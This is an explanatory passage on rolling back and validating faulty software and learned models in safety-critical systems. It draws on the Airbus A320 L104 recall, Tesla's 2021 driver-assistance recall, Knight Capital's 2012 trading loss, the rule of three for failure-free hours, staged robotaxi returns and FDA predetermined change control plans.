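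The labour was cheap, but the order arrived on the busy weekend after Thanksgiving. The table uses figures from ch-aviation (2025).

| Airline | Airbus narrowbodies in fleet | Needed correction | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 485 | 209, after a first count of 340 | Expected to finish nearly all on 29 November |
| IndiGo | 364 | About 200 | Nearly all done by the morning of 29 November, with no cancellations |
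| Turkish | 177 | 8 | Checked on 29 November |
| Avianca | 136 | Not reported | Stopped selling tickets for travel-disrupted days until 8 December |

American Airlines initially overcounted its affected aircraft by 131. An operator that records exactly which version each unit runs can avoid withdrawing sound units. By 1 December, Airbus had fewer than 100 aircraft left to modify.

The rollback met all three conditions reasonably well. EASA attributes the weakness to a software update, and L103+ had recently flown on the same type of aircraft. Airbus had developed L104 to reduce the risk of losing control in flight, according to AeroMorning's *Why Has the ELAC L104 Alert Turned into a Global Recall?*, so returning to L103+ gave up that protection. But airlines had flown without it before, and L104's weakness could in the worst case cause a movement strong enough to break the aircraft.

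EASA acted before investigators had reached firm conclusions about the cause (FlightGlobal, *A320 grounding linked to software update*). It was also unclear how software could make a computer more sensitive to radiation. Ladkin (2025), in *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, suggested that the new program might act on easily corrupted data, or that the hardware might also differ.

Dewi Daniels, an engineer who helped write the main standard for aviation software, gives a fuller explanation in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (May 2026). A high-energy particle can flip a bit in a computer's memory or processor. Programmers can guard against this by keeping three copies of each critical value, so the program can detect and repair a corrupted one. Daniels suspects L104 added a function without enough protection of this kind, and that the aircraft's other computing channels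 did not check it. That remains a guess, and the US investigation was still open when Daniels wrote.

A long wait for certainty would have been hard to justify because the aircraft were safe on the ground, most needed only a few hours' work, and the replacement was familiar.

EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) replaced the emergency order on 8 July 2026. It kept the requirement to remove L104 but identified the affected computers by part number. It also accepted later computers that Airbus approves, as long as they do not run L104, so airlines can install a repaired version without asking EASA for an exception. Airlines had to update their flight manuals within seven days of 22 July, when the directive took effect.

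An operator of a learned model will seldom have an earlier version as good as L103+. The aircraft that L103+ controls had not changed, but drift can put a stored model out of date.

### Tesla's update and Knight Capital's servers

Tesla went through a similar sequence in less than two days, with a fault that involved neural networks. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021) describes an update that the company sent to testers of its driver-assistance software late on Saturday 23 October 2021. When a car woke from standby, two of its chips could fail to communicate properly. The networks that processed video then ran less consistently and sometimes misjudged the speed of other vehicles, which could set off false collision warnings or make the car brake suddenly.

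Complaints arrived the next morning. Within hours, Tesla cancelled the update for cars that had not installed it. In cars that already had it, the company switched off collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, restored an earlier version, or did both. By Sunday evening, engineers could reliably reproduce the fault and had written a correction. They tested the correction overnight, began sending it out on Monday morning, and switched the safety functions back on in cars that had it.

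The networks needed no retraining. Replaying stored video on an office computer might not have revealed the fault, because it arose between two chips in the car. Engineers should therefore try to reproduce a fault on the same hardware, starting from the same state.

Tesla knew of 39 customer reports that might relate to the fault and knew of no crashes. It had sent the faulty update to a limited group, so it reached only 11,728 cars. Tesla declared a recall on Tuesday, after the repair had begun. According to InsideEVs, NHTSA requires a recall notice whenever a remote update deals with a defect that poses an unreasonable safety risk. When Tesla filed its first report that Friday, all but 17 of the cars had the correction.

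Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, made things worse by rolling back its software. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US markets regulator, the SEC, describes how the firm prepared its order-routing software for a new trading programme in July 2012. A technician copied the new code to seven servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work.

The eighth server still held a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, engineers had moved the counter Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and did not retest the function. The new code also reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on.

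When trading opened on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth server, the signal started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because its check for when to stop no longer worked. Knight's staff then removed the new code from the seven good servers. Incoming orders still carried the signal, so it started Power Peg on those servers too. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than four million trades. Knight lost over $460 million.

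The rollback failed the first and third checks because the fault was on the only server without the new code, and the earlier version no longer suited the incoming orders. Comparing the eight servers would probably have shown this, but staff could not quickly tell where the unwanted trades came from. Nobody had acted on the 97 emails that Knight's system sent from 8:01 that morning, which mentioned an error with Power Peg.

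Knight could also have moved to a safe state by disconnecting from the market while it investigated, but the SEC found that its staff had no clear guidance on when to do so. Tesla first switched functions off, which stopped the harm and gave its engineers time to find the cause. A robotaxi company that sees a fault spread during a rollback should similarly stop the installation and bring the cars to a safe place before trying another version.

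### What a repaired model has to prove

A repaired version needs stronger evidence than an earlier one because it has no service record. The first step is to reproduce the fault in the suspect version. If engineers cannot reproduce it, passing a test proves little about the repaired version, since the suspect version might have passed the same test.

The next step is to show that the fault is gone. Engineers often repair a model by training it on the cases it got wrong, so it may have learned only those cases. Suppose a driving model missed an obstacle in 40 of 1,000 foggy scenes. The engineers can use some of the scenes to repair the model, but they need others to test it, preferably from different places and days. If the repaired model still missed an obstacle in 4% of scenes, it would have less than a one in 20 chance of getting through 75 new scenes without a miss.

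Engineers then have to check the repaired version for new faults. A programmer who corrects one line of ordinary software can often work out what else the change might affect, but retraining can change a model's output on any input. Suppose the repaired version corrects 60 errors in a set of 20,000 old cases and makes 45 new ones. Engineers should examine all 45, even though the total has fallen by 15, because if 30 of them involve cyclists, the repair has replaced one dangerous fault with another.

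After these tests, the repaired version can run in shadow mode. This shows how it handles current conditions, but not how the system would respond to it. For example, a shadow controller's steering commands are not carried out, so a fault that builds up over several corrections may stay hidden. Live use is the only way to reveal such a fault, and should begin on a small scale.

### The rule of three

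The rule of three shows how much a clean record proves. If a model fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of no failure in n hours is e^(−λn). This falls to 5% when λn is ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. After n hours without a failure, an operator can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about

3/n per hour.

Supporting a claim of at most one failure in a million hours (10⁻⁶ an hour) requires 3 million hours of operation without a failure. One machine running day and night would take more than 340 years to reach that total. If one failure occurs, the total required rises to about 4.7 million hours.

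A month without a second failure is weak evidence of safety, even across a large fleet. Suppose that all 6,000 A320 aircraft had L104, flew 3,000 hours a year each, and had no second upset in the 29 days between the JetBlue flight and the directive. They would have flown about 1.4 million hours, and the upper limit on the rate of upsets would still have been about 2 × 10⁻⁶ an hour. At that rate, EASA stops setting deadlines for fixing catastrophic defects and grounds the aircraft instead.

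The failure-free hours also have to include the conditions that trigger the fault. If 2% of driving time is in fog, 3 million failure-free hours include only 60,000 in fog, so the upper limit on the failure rate in fog is 50 times the overall limit.

Few operators can wait for millions of failure-free hours. They need less evidence about the model if they keep a monitor and a fallback behind it. If harm occurs only when the model fails and the monitor misses the failure, a model that fails once in 1,000 hours and a monitor that misses one failure in 1,000 give a harm rate of 10⁻⁶ an hour. About 3,000 failure-free hours and 3,000 successful tests of the monitor would support those figures. Multiplying the two rates is valid only if the monitor does not tend to fail in the same situations as the model.

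### Returning in stages

A staged return limits how many people a remaining fault can affect. In the next table, a robotaxi company returns its cars to service in three 30-day stages. Each car drives ten hours a day, and no failures occur.

| Cars in the stage | Hours driven | Total clean hours | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 hours |
| 100 | 30,000 | 33,000 | 1 in 11,000 hours |
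| 1,000 | 300,000 | 333,000 | 1 in 111,000 hours |

Even if the first stage has no failures, the second may have many. If the true rate were one failure per 1,000 hours, the company should expect 30 in the second stage. It could prevent most of them by stopping at the first failure, which would come after about a day, because 100 cars drive 1,000 hours a day. But if staff took a week to recognise that failure, about seven more would happen in the meantime. The company should therefore specify in its written plan who looks for failures, how quickly, and what stops the return.

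Each stage should include the conditions that caused the original fault, with close supervision at first. If fog caused the fault, running ten cars in a city without fog would add hours without a fault but no evidence about how the cars handle fog. The operator should also keep the fallback ready, including any nurses or drivers hired for the interim, until the last stage is over. The fault may recur, as it did when Waymo's cars returned to freeways in 2026 and entered closed lanes again within months.

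### Updates that regulators approve in advance

A hospital may have to wait for a regulator to review a repair as well as for the manufacturer to make it. According to RAPS, an association for regulatory professionals, manufacturers typically have to submit certain changes to a medical device for review before making them. The FDA lets manufacturers of AI devices avoid some of this delay with a predetermined change control plan, which it reviews together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission for each.

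The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) asks for a description of the planned changes, the method for developing, testing and installing them, and an assessment of their impact. The FDA expects the description to be detailed and specific, according to Innolitics, a consultancy that reproduces an earlier edition of the guidance. A plan might allow a manufacturer to retrain an image-reading model on scans from new machines, as long as the model still finds a stated share of bleeds in every group of patients. Some changes still need a new submission, as Brown and Szewczyk explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025).

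Saving time can greatly reduce the added risk. For the hospital's deterioration alert, switching to manual checks for a week adds a risk of 0.017. If the repair had to wait 90 days for review, the added risk would be 0.10.

The FDA's summary of the guidance does not mention rollback. Since a plan covers only the changes it describes, a manufacturer that wants to be able to roll back quickly should list rollback in the plan, along with the tests the earlier version must pass on current data. If the plan doesn't list rollback, the manufacturer should ask the FDA before launch whether returning to an already cleared version needs a new submission. Even with a plan, a manufacturer that rolls back to reduce a health risk probably still has to report the correction within 10 working days.

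These plans suit foreseeable changes better than emergencies. Retraining on new scans is easy to describe years ahead, but repairing an unexpected fault may need a different network or an extra input that the plan doesn't cover. International regulators finalised their own document on such plans in August 2026, but it applies only to medical device software, so a grid operator or robotaxi company has to consult its own regulator's rules on updates.
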